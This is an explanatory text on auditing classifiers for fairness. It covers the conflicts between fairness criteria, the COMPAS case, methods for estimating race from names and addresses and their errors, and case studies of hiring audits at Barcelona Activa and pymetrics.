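The best argument for comparing selection rates is that no one has to decide who was qualified, so prejudice in performance records cannot distort the comparison. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises the main objections. An employer could choose carefully from one group and carelessly from another and still have equal selection rates. Requiring equal rates also rules out a perfect classifier when base rates differ. A screener that selected exactly the 500 qualified applicants in group A and the 200 in group B would have an impact ratio of 0.40, the same as the flawed screener.

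Hardt and colleagues instead propose equalized odds, which requires true and false positive rates to be equal across groups. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. The appeal is that, for example, people who would repay a loan have the same chance of receiving one whatever their group. A perfect classifier always passes, but one that works well only for the majority fails. Hardt and colleagues also argue that the requirement makes the decision-maker bear the consequences of poor predictions about a minority, which gives it a reason to collect better data.

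Employers can calculate precision from the outcomes of the people selected, but true and false positive rates also depend on outcomes for rejected applicants, which employers seldom have. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls equal precision across groups "predictive parity". If 80 percent of recommended applicants from one group do well and only 60 percent from another, a manager who knows this has a reason to discount recommendations of applicants from the second group.

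Calibration extends the same idea to every score. COMPAS, a program that estimates a US defendant's risk of reoffending, was not calibrated by sex. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) found that among defendants who scored 7 out of 10, women reoffended less than half the time and men more than 60 percent of the time. The score ignored sex, so a judge who relied on it would detain some women who posed less risk than men the judge released. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women to avoid this.

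### Why they conflict

The conflict between precision and error rates follows from counting. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates, and PPV its precision. As shares of the whole group, the correct selections are p × TPR and the mistaken ones are (1 − p) × FPR. Precision fixes the ratio of mistaken to correct selections at (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

(1 − p) × FPR = p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV

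Dividing by 1 − p gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In the example, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 15 percent for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 3.75 percent for group B. If two groups have equal precision and true positive rates but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier makes no false positives or finds no qualified people.

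Equalizing the false positive rates shifts the inequality to the share of qualified applicants selected. To lower group A's false positive rate to 3.75 percent without changing its precision, the screener would have to select only 15 percent of group A's qualified applicants, compared with 60 percent of group B's.

Selection rates conflict with the other criteria too. A group's selection rate is p × TPR/PPV, so when true positive rates and precision are equal, the impact ratio is the ratio of the base rates, here 20/50 = 0.40. To reach 0.80 by selecting more of group B, the screener would need to take 300 of its members. Only 200 are qualified, so at least a third of those selected from group B would be unqualified. If the screener instead selected 120 qualified and 30 unqualified people from each group, selection rates and precision would be equal, but a qualified applicant's chance of selection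 would be 24 percent in group A and 60 percent in group B.

Equal selection rates are even harder to reconcile with equalized odds. A group's selection rate is also p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by

(p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR)

With unequal base rates, this is zero only if the classifier selects unqualified people as often as qualified ones, which makes it useless.

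Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that represent probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Within each group, a share s of the people with score s have the outcome.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

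All three can hold only if the classifier predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

A short calculation shows why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p. If the average is x among people with the outcome and y among those without it, then p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

Suppose a risk score is calibrated within each of two groups, so the average score in each group equals its base rate p, the share of people with the positive outcome. Let x be the average score of people in a group who have that outcome, and y the average score of those who don't. Then px + (1 − p)y = p. If x and y must also be the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions, for instance by giving everyone the base rate as their score,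 but they don't guarantee that a particular classifier does so.

### The COMPAS dispute

Both theorems arose from a dispute over COMPAS. In 2016, ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and searched public records for new offences within two years of scoring. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats scores of 5 to 10 as higher risk and gives the counts used in this table.

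| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. As Chouldechova explains, the company argued that the right test was precision, which was similar for both groups. Other researchers pointed out that the scores were also calibrated by race.

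Chouldechova's identity explains how both sides could be right about the numbers. If COMPAS's precision and true positive rate had been the same for Black defendants as for White ones, the difference in base rates alone would have raised the false positive rate for Black defendants from 23 to 38 percent. The rest of the gap arose because COMPAS identified 72 percent of the Black defendants who reoffended, compared with 52 percent of the White defendants who did.

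The errors can still do harm, even given this explanation. Chouldechova considers a court that gives every higher-risk defendant the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalty for Black defendants then exceeds that for White defendants by the difference in false positive rates times the range of penalties. If the maximum is 12 months longer than the minimum, the 21-point difference adds about two and a half months. Adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and the severity of the charge lowered the odds of a higher-risk rating for Black defendants who did not reoffend from 2.6 to 1.7 times those for White defendants who did not reoffend.

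A judge who wants to know what a high score means should look at precision or calibration, while a defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate. Statistics cannot settle whose concern should take priority. The exact figures deserve some caution because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports that ProPublica made an important error in preparing its two-year data.

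### Where people lie relative to the threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that group error rates are poor evidence of discrimination even without the impossibility results. Error rates depend on how many people in each group lie far above or below the threshold, as well as on how the classifier treats people near it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Suppose a lender's scores give each applicant's true chance of repaying, and it approves everyone with a score of at least 0.5.

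| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a score of 0.9 | 400 | 100 |
| Applicants with a score of 0.6 | 300 | 300 |
| Applicants with a score of 0.2 | 300 | 600 |
| Selection rate | 70% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 69% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 21% |
| Precision | 77% | 68% |

The lender treats any two people identically if they have the same chance of repaying, but every measure in the table differs between groups. Even precision differs, although the scores are perfectly calibrated, because more of group A's approved applicants are well above the threshold.

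Making the rates equal would generally require different thresholds for each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending in the Broward County data and assumed that the best policy was to detain anyone with a risk above 25 percent. The best way to equalise false positive rates was to use a threshold of 17 percent for one group and 31 percent for the other. They print the 17 percent threshold beside Black defendants, but this must be a slip, because they then explain that White defendants would face the stricter threshold, which is the lower one. The policy would detain some White defendants whom it would be better to release, and release some Black defendants whose likely victims live in Black communities.

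False positive rates can also improve for bad reasons. If the police began arresting more low-risk Black people for minor drug offences, and courts released them before trial, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall because more people would not reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel also made the predictions for Black defendants steadily less accurate, and the false positive rates became equal when those predictions were barely better than guessing.

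They prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. This is a sensible starting point when the risk estimates are good and mistakes are about equally harmful for everyone. They acknowledge that this approach works less well when one person's outcome affects others, as in admissions to a college that values a diverse class.

A gap in error rates is therefore a reason for an auditor to investigate, not proof of a double standard. An auditor who has scores as well as decisions can learn more by comparing how often people just above the threshold repay in each group. In the table, applicants with a score of 0.6 repay 60 percent of the time in both groups. If the lender had secretly required a higher score from group B, group B's lowest-scoring approved borrowers would repay more often than group A's.

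Calibration isn't enough to rule out discrimination either. Suppose that half the people in a mostly Black neighbourhood have a 95 percent chance of repaying a loan and half have a 65 percent chance. A bank that looks only at the neighbourhood will give all of them a score of 80 percent. The score is calibrated, since 80 percent of them would repay, but a cut-off of 85 percent excludes them all, including those with a 95 percent chance of repaying. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. An auditor should therefore check what relevant information a calibrated score leaves out.

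### How severe the conflicts are in practice

The theorems concern exact equality, which no real classifier achieves. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study of 18 real datasets that found many models satisfying several conflicting criteria to within small disparities. But Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which nearly satisfying all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The two findings are compatible, because base rates are sometimes close and a "small" disparity can mean different things.

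If the base rates in the screening example were 25 and 20 percent instead of 50 and 20, equal precision and true positive rates would produce false positive rates of 5 and 3.75 percent. The impact ratio would be exactly 0.80, and few people would consider the conflict serious.

With base rates of 2 and 1 percent, the false positive rates would be about 0.3 and 0.15 percent. An auditor who allowed differences of up to one percentage point would see no problem, but the impact ratio would be 0.50. How severe a conflict looks therefore depends partly on whether the auditor measures differences or ratios.

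The conflict is more substantial in the COMPAS figures. Giving Black defendants the same error rates as White defendants would raise precision to 70 percent for Black defendants and leave it at 59 percent for White defendants. This would replace gaps of about 20 points in both error rates with an 11-point gap in precision. Chouldechova suggests that accepting unequal precision may be the best choice in some cases. Keeping precision equal while matching false positive rates would mean missing about 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffend.

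Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, generalise the older results using a common grouping of the criteria. Independence requires the same distribution of scores in every group. Separation requires the same distribution across groups among people with the same outcome. Sufficiency requires people with the same score to have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score satisfies more than one of these. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines one such pair, equal selection rates and equalized odds, because it is important in current practice.

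Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that passing any finite list of criteria cannot certify that a classifier is fair. If the groups' data differ in any way, the classifier always violates some other criterion, even when base rates are equal. However, under the theorem, a difference in the average of almost any function of people's features is a violation, and many such differences would matter to nobody. The theorem is a good reason not to call a classifier "certified fair", but it doesn't show that every classifier treats someone unjustly.

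They also studied the tradeoff between removing information about group membership and keeping information that predicts the outcome. Partial removal can preserve some predictive value, but more is lost as the gap in base rates grows. An auditor should therefore report the base rates alongside the other measures, because they largely determine how much the criteria are likely to conflict.

### When the outcome records are biased

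Every criterion in this section except equal selection rates relies on records of who was qualified, repaid a loan or reoffended. If those records are wrong more often for one group, a classifier can meet these criteria and still treat that group worse.

In the screener example, suppose supervisors wrongly recorded 100 good workers from group B as poor. The screener, trained on similar records, selected 10 of them and rejected 90.

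| Group B | According to the records | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 43% |
| False positive rate | 3.75% | 2.9% |
| Precision | 80% | 87% |

According to the records, qualified people have the same 60 percent chance of being selected in both groups. In reality, qualified people in group B have a 43 percent chance, and the people the screener selects from group B are better on average than those it selects from group A. A score calibrated to the records would also underestimate group B's ability. The selection rate is still 15 percent, but you can't tell from it alone how much of the gap the supervisors caused.

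The COMPAS data have a similar weakness because they record arrests and charges rather than crimes. Chouldechova notes that US police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in the figures then available, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did. If the police are more likely to catch Black offenders than White ones, a score calibrated to arrests will overstate the relative risk of Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less prone to this bias than arrests for minor drug offences.

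Changing the data until the usual measures look equal may not remove the disparity between groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to give the groups equal base rates, which removed the mathematical source of the conflict. The classifier then appeared to reach parity on traditional measures, but when they measured the disparity with data from an audit study, about 10 percent remained.

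### Group gaps and name-swap results

A classifier can have adverse impact without using names, as with the pymetrics models, and a name-swap test will not reveal that impact. If the screener at the start of this section used only a test of job skills, its flip rate would be zero but its impact ratio would still be 0.40.

The reverse can happen when another input offsets a penalty for names. Suppose a different screener gives applicants up to 100 points for a skills test and selects anyone who totals at least 60. It deducts 10 points for a name typical of group B and adds 20 points for a second language. Test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups, whether or not applicants list a second language. Sixty percent of applicants in group B list one, compared with 10 percent in group A.

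| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate with a second language | 60% | 50% |
| Selection rate without one | 40% | 30% |
| Overall selection rate | 42% | 42% |

The impact ratio is 1.00, so the screener passes the four-fifths rule. But among applicants with the same language skills, members of group B are 10 percentage points less likely to be selected. A name-swap test would detect this penalty. Giving group B's applicants names typical of group A would raise their selection rate from 42 to 52 percent, and the opposite swap would lower group A's from 42 to 32 percent. The flip rate would be 10 percent, and every change would favour the group A name.

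The 40 percent of group B without a second language would receive the penalty with nothing to offset it. Removing the penalty would raise group B's selection rate from 42 to 52 percent while group A's stayed at 42, so treating names equally would create a gap between the groups.

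## Measuring disparities when race or sex is not recorded

An auditor needs to know each applicant's group to compare selection or error rates between groups, but many organisations don't hold this information. For example, US mortgage lenders must collect applicants' race, but lenders generally may not require it for credit cards or car loans.

When race is not recorded, auditors often estimate it from applicants' names and addresses, leaving the names unchanged rather than swapping them as in a name-swap test. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, used such estimates in a case against the car lender Ally Bank that led to a $98 million settlement (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*).

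### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two sets of US census figures: the racial make-up of people with each common surname, and where people of each race live. Let r be a person's race, s their surname and g the area where they live. Bayes' rule gives

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r, s) / P(g | s)

The census figures don't supply P(g | r, s), the share of people with a given race and surname who live in the area. BISG therefore assumes that among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated, so that P(g | r, s) = P(g | r). The probabilities must add up to 1, which gives

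P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

where the sum covers every racial group r′.

Suppose that 55 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black, but the applicant lives in an area where few Black people live.

| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability from the surname | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Residents of the area per 100,000 people in the group | 10 | 2 | 5 |
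| Product | 4.00 | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| Product divided by the total, 5.35 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The surname alone suggests that the applicant is Black, but adding the address makes White the likeliest group.

The independence assumption is only approximately true. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that the census puts people of Chinese, Indian and Filipino descent in one Asian category. An Asian person named Gupta is more likely than other Asian people to live in the eastern United States, so surname and address are correlated even among people of the same race. Some surnames are also missing from the census table. According to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026), the table covers about 90 percent of voters, and standard BISG gives everyone else the same generic starting probabilities.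 Few other settings have a table of surnames by race, so *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes a version that uses lists of names associated with particular groups.

Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) also multiplies by P(f | r), the share of people of race r who have the first name f. It assumes that first name, surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. If the applicant's first name were six times as common among Black people as among White people, and twice as common among others as among White people, the probabilities would become 0.36 White, 0.59 Black and 0.05 other, making Black the most likely group again.

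An auditor can estimate sex from first names in much the same way. Addresses add little to the estimate because men and women mostly live in the same places.

### How accurate the estimates are

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared the racial group BIFSG rated most likely for each of 1.85 million North Carolina voters with the race the voter had reported. BIFSG correctly labelled 91 percent of White voters but only 65 percent of Black voters, and it labelled nearly a third of Black voters as White. The study reports 74 percent accuracy for the Black group, but this is the share of people labelled Black who were Black, so it doesn't count the Black voters whom BIFSG missed.

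BIFSG is also less accurate for some women, because many take their husband's surname. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, used voter files from six Southern states and found that BIFSG correctly labelled 55 percent of Asian women and 65 percent of Asian men, and 79 percent of Hispanic women and 86 percent of Hispanic men.

North Carolina's older files record the surnames women used before changing them. Among Hispanic women who shared a new surname with a partner of another race, BIFSG correctly classified 11 percent using the new surname and 51 percent using the old one. Women who share a surname with a partner of another race account for about half of the accuracy gap between Asian men and women. An audit of loans to Asian women would tend to miss these women, so its estimate would be wrong if lenders treated them differently from other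 Asian women.

Other tools estimate ethnicity from the name alone. In *Equal accuracy for Andrew and Abubakar*, Hafner, Peifer and Hafner (2023) tested three of them on the names of UK company officers. EthnicityEstimator was trained on the UK census, NamePrism on emails and Twitter, and Ethnicolr on Wikipedia. The tools correctly classified between 33 and 38 percent of African names, compared with 64 to 80 percent of British or Anglo-American ones. EthnicityEstimator recognised 95 percent of Chinese names but only 16 percent of Caribbean ones. In more than two thirds of the categories, the tools were more accurate on men's names than on women's. NamePrism recognised 79 percent of Arab men's names and 63 percent of Arab women's.

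Some of these errors may come from the benchmark, which used nationality in place of ethnicity. A White South African named Smith would count as African, and a tool that classified him as British would be marked wrong. An auditor still can't assume that a tool with good overall accuracy works equally well for the groups under study.

### From probabilities to a gap

The simplest way to use the probabilities is to assign each person to their most likely group and compare the groups as if the labels were correct. Some auditors label only people whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8, and leave out the rest.

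Weighting avoids these all-or-nothing labels. The applicant in the first example would count as 0.75 of a White applicant and 0.21 of a Black one. If pᵢᵣ is the probability that person i belongs to group r, and yᵢ is 1 if the classifier selects that person and 0 if not, the group's estimated selection rate is

Σ pᵢᵣ yᵢ / Σ pᵢᵣ

In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain when each method goes wrong. In their example, 70 of the 100 applicants in a high-income neighbourhood belong to group A and 30 to group B. In a low-income neighbourhood, the numbers are reversed. The auditor knows only where people live, so the likeliest-group method assigns everyone in the first neighbourhood to A and everyone in the second to B.

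One lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the low-income one. A second approves 70 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B in the high-income neighbourhood, and 20 and 30 percent in the low-income one. For comparison, suppose a third lender swaps the two groups' rates, approving 80 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B in the high-income neighbourhood, and 30 and 20 percent in the low-income one. The table shows the actual gap (group A's approval rate minus group B's, in percentage points) and each method's estimate of it.

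| Lender | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides by neighbourhood alone | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours B among neighbours | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Favours A among neighbours | 30 | 54 | 22 |

Assigning each person to their most likely group overstates all three gaps because it treats the difference between neighbourhoods as a difference between races. It can also understate a gap, for instance if a lender strongly favours group A within each neighbourhood but approves similar numbers of people in both.

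Weighting measures the first lender's gap correctly because the decision depends only on the information used to estimate race. It understates the third lender's gap because it assigns neighbours the same approval rate whatever their race. Weighting therefore understates the gap when a lender treats White applicants better than Black applicants with the same names and addresses, which may be what an auditor is looking for.

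Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race. The likeliest-group method overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. Raising the threshold tended to increase the overstatement, and going from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5 to 63 percent. Without the true labels, an auditor can't tell which threshold is best. The public data contained no surnames, so the team estimated race from the census tract alone. The errors could be larger or smaller with BISG.

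A classifier's output usually depends only on its inputs, so an auditor who estimated race from all of those inputs could in principle avoid the bias in weighting. That would require a separate dataset containing both people's race and everything the classifier uses, which auditors rarely have.

### Using surnames to correct the estimate

McCartan and colleagues propose a correction called BIRDiE, which assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other recorded characteristics. If that holds, then among people who match on place and those characteristics, outcomes differ between surnames only because the surnames differ in racial make-up.

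Suppose half the applicants in an area have a surname that is 80 percent Black and 20 percent White there, and a lender approves 54 percent of them. The other half have a surname with the opposite make-up, and the lender approves 66 percent. The only approval rates that fit both surnames are 50 percent for Black applicants and 70 percent for White ones:

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 54

0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 70 = 66

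The gap is 20 points, whereas weighting would put it at about 7. BIRDiE applies this reasoning to thousands of surnames at once.

In North Carolina, the Democratic registration rates of White and Black voters differ by 54.6 percentage points. The most popular BISG-based estimator estimated the gap at 24.1 points, and BIRDiE estimated it at 48.5.

BIRDiE's assumption fails if the decision-maker reacts to the surname itself. An auditor who can query the classifier can check for this by swapping surnames. Married surnames also cause errors, because women who take the surname of a husband of another race may differ from other women of their own race. Dasanaike found that BIRDiE estimated the gap in party support between Asian men and women at nearly twice its actual size. Replacing married surnames with maiden names, where the records contain them, removed much of the error.

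### Estimated race in a regression

Auditors often want to compare people of the same age or with the same type of policy, so they put estimated race into a regression alongside those factors. Colorado's insurance regulator proposed in 2023 that life insurers do this every year using BIFSG.

Xin and colleagues tested the approach by assigning each North Carolina voter the average car insurance quote for their ZIP code, age and sex. These were not the premiums voters paid. Every quote assumed the same car and a clean driving record, so race could be related to the quote only through those three characteristics. The table shows how many dollars higher each group's average monthly quote was than White voters'.

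| Group | Self-reported race | Effect of mixing alone | BIFSG's likeliest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

The middle column shows what happens when mislabelled people are mixed into each group and nothing else goes wrong. If βₖ is the average for true group k, the average for everyone with label j becomes

Σ (share of people labelled j who belong to k) × βₖ

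About 74 percent of the people labelled Black were Black and 22 percent were White. If each person's quote had equalled the average for their true group, the average quote would have been $2.08 above the White average for people labelled Black and $0.37 above it for people labelled White, mainly because 11 percent of the latter were Black. The estimated gap would then have been $1.71, about a third less than the true gap. White people were the largest group and had the lowest quotes, so those mislabelled as members of other groups lowered those groups' estimates towards the White average.

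Xin and colleagues prove that mislabelling can't increase the overall variation between groups if, for every pair of groups, equal numbers are mislabelled in each direction. That condition held only loosely in North Carolina, where BIFSG labelled about 140,000 Black voters White and 82,000 White voters Black.

But the actual regression put the gap for Black voters at $3.42, more than the true $2.66. BIFSG's errors depended on the racial make-up of the ZIP code, and so did the quotes. It tends to assign people to the group that predominates locally, so its labels partly reflect where people live. After adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the estimated gap was still too large, at $2.27 compared with $1.74 for self-reported race. An auditor therefore can't treat a gap based on estimated race as a minimum, even though mixing groups tends to shrink it.

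### The range of gaps the data allow

Kallus and colleagues ask what an auditor can conclude without assumptions about how race relates to the outcome. The auditor has one dataset with decisions, names and addresses, and another with race, names and addresses, but no way to match the individuals. If a is the share of people with a particular name and address who are Black, and b is the share whom the lender approves, then the share who are both must lie between

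max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

Suppose a neighbourhood has 70 White and 30 Black applicants, and the lender approves 60 of the 100. It may have approved none of the Black applicants or all of them. The gap in approval rates could therefore be anywhere from 86 percentage points in favour of White applicants to 57 in favour of Black applicants, and more data of the same kind would not narrow this range.

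Better information about race narrows the range of possible gaps. Suppose names and addresses divide 200 applicants into two sets of 100, one 98 percent White and the other 98 percent Black. If the lender approves 80 of the first set and 50 of the second, the gap in approval rates must be between 26 and 34 percentage points in favour of White applicants. The range shrinks to a single value only if names and addresses perfectly predict either race or the decision, or if the auditor adds a strong assumption such as the one behind weighting.

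Kallus and colleagues calculated these ranges for 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income to estimate race. All the ranges contained the true gap, but they were too wide to rule out a gap of zero. In a second test, on software that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they used genetic variants closely related to both race and the right dose. This time the range was narrow enough to show that the software was less likely to recognise the need for a high dose in Asian patients than in other patients.

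An auditor who reports a single figure should also give this range and state the assumption used to produce the figure. If the range includes zero, the evidence for a disparity depends on that assumption.

### Objections to inferring race

People who give a lender their name and address to apply for a loan have not agreed to be classified by race. Some may have declined to state their race, and the auditor assigns them one anyway. The label may be wrong, or they may reject it. A company that stores these labels could also leak them or use them to make decisions.

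Hafner and colleagues acknowledge these objections and add that official racial categories have historically helped entrench inequality. They still support inferring ethnicity, but only to study large groups, because inequalities are hard to uncover without any data. EthnicityEstimator enforces this limit by requiring at least 100 names and returning only their overall ethnic composition. This protects individuals better than labeling each person would, but an auditor who needs selection rates would have to submit the selected and rejected applicants as separate lists.

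### Alternatives to inference

The most direct alternative is to ask applicants their race. Chen and colleagues note that US lenders may invite applicants to state it voluntarily if the lender explains that the answer is only for checking compliance and won't affect the decision. Asking respects consent and avoids the errors of inferring race from names, but many people don't answer, as in the pymetrics data, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Asking before the decision at least prevents the outcome from influencing who answers. The auditor can also use the answers to check how well BISG works on the same applicants.

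*Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* (2025) found that delays in recording patients' race also distorted measured health disparities. Using BIFSG to fill in the missing race data did not reliably help, and often overstated how common conditions were in minority groups.

A trusted third party can keep people's answers about their race or sex from the company being audited. Xin and colleagues cite a 2023 UK government report that recommends such intermediaries. The company could send the intermediary its decision on each applicant under a code number, and the intermediary would match it with the applicant's race and return only the rates for each group. The company never learns anyone's race, but applicants have to trust the intermediary, which holds sensitive data that someone could steal.

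With encrypted linkage, no single organisation needs to hold the answers. In a simple version, the applicant's device splits the answer into two numbers, one for the lender and one for the auditor. Suppose 1 means membership of group B, 0 means any other group, and totals start again from 0 on reaching 1,000. A member of group B might send 417 to the lender and 584 to the auditor, which add up to 1,001 and so count as 1. Someone outside the group might send 417 and 583, which add up to 1,000 and so count as 0. The first number is random, so neither organisation can learn anything about the answer from its own number.

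Each organisation adds up its numbers for the approved applicants. Combining the two totals gives the number of approved applicants from group B, provided it is below 1,000. Repeating the calculation for everyone who applied gives the number of applicants from group B, and so the group's approval rate. The method no longer keeps applicants' answers private if the two organisations share their individual numbers, and a total for a very small group can still expose someone. In 2018, Chen and colleagues gave the lack of secure methods for this kind of audit as a reason that auditors had to rely on estimates. Encryption also doesn't fill in missing answers, although applicants may be more willing to respond if the lender can't see what they say.

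## Getting access to systems in use, and what their records show

What an auditor can establish about a deployed classifier depends heavily on the access its owner allows. This access comes in roughly four kinds.

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Outside queries | Whether changing a name or another input changes the output | Who really applies, and how they fare |
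| Test accounts or paired advertisements | How the finished service treats different people | Why it does so, and often who those people are |
| Decision records | Selection rates for real applicants, and error rates if someone recorded the outcomes | What the system would have decided if an input had been different |
| The model itself | Which inputs it uses and what it would decide in any case | What happened in use, unless the auditor also has records |

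An auditor with the model's code but no decision records can miss gaps that a table of outcomes would reveal immediately. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, cites Casper and colleagues, who argue that black-box access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit and that auditors should also see the model's internals and learn how an organisation developed and uses it.

### Testing the product rather than the base model

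A résumé screener built on a general-purpose language model consists of more than the model and its instructions. The vendor may also delete names or discard applicants who lack certain keywords. Someone sets the threshold for a recommendation, and a recruiter may overrule the result.

Any of these steps can create a disparity or remove one. If the product deletes names before the model reads a résumé, the base model's bias toward some names may never affect an applicant. If a filter requires five years of unbroken employment, it may exclude more women than men even if the model treats them identically.

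Small gaps can also accumulate. Suppose applicants must pass a keyword filter, a model and a recruiter, and group B passes each stage at 0.9 times group A's rate. Each stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the impact ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73.

### A public job agency in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers using a commercial search platform called TalentClue. Staff turn each employer's request into filters and keywords, search the platform, review the profiles it returns and send the employer a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell, of the auditing firm Eticas, analysed about 497,000 records, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

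Men and women had statistically indistinguishable outcomes overall. But in shortlisting for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's impact ratio was 0.786, and women aged 46 to 55 had a ratio of 0.77. The ratio for non-binary candidates was 0.295, although the data included only 285 of them. The data included no candidates aged 55 or over, while people of that age made up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force.

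The two ratios for women are only slightly below four fifths. The records did not include skills or work experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not check whether the men and women were equally qualified. Gender was also missing from 24 percent of records.

Five years of internal data were not enough to determine which stage caused the gaps. The agency had not recorded which profiles the platform left out, how staff chose keywords or why they shortlisted some candidates and not others. TalentClue had not told the agency how its matching worked. Bias in the ranking could therefore have produced the same records as bias among staff. The gender gap in shortlisting also fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so results from a single year would not have represented the whole period.

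### Four years of pymetrics recommendations

Bommasani and colleagues analysed pymetrics records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The applications were made between December 2018 and December 2022, and pymetrics scored them from online games rather than names or résumés. Under the data agreement, pymetrics had 30 days to review the study and could remove confidential information, but it could not veto the findings.

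Bommasani and colleagues examined all the applications together, then each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions analysed | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
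| Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | 75 | 136 | 46 | 17 |
| Positions with adverse impact, corrected | 47 | 82 | 6 | 4 |
| Share of the group's applications sent to the corrected positions | 14.74% | 25.87% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

The pooled figures pass the four-fifths rule, since 52.5 divided by 58.3 is 0.90. But there was adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions analysed for them, or 10.6 percent.

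With the Benjamini–Hochberg correction set at 5 percent, about four of the 82 positions may be false positives. Without the correction, the count rises to 136, or 17.6 percent. The corrected count is better for describing the vendor as a whole. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much in enforcement, because a regulator can investigate a single employer.

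The 25.87 percent figure also uses the corrected list. It represents 39,986 applications and is much higher than 10.6 percent because some of the 82 positions were very popular. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study, describes it as the share of Black applicants, but it is the share of their applications. Among Black applicants, 30.7 percent applied to at least one of these positions. If the models had recommended Black applicants to the 82 positions at the same rate as the most recommended group, another 11,513 applications would have received a recommendation.

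These results do not show that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance, so they could not tell whether the models selected good workers or whether a less harmful alternative existed. They also did not know whom the employers hired.

### Why pooling hid the gaps

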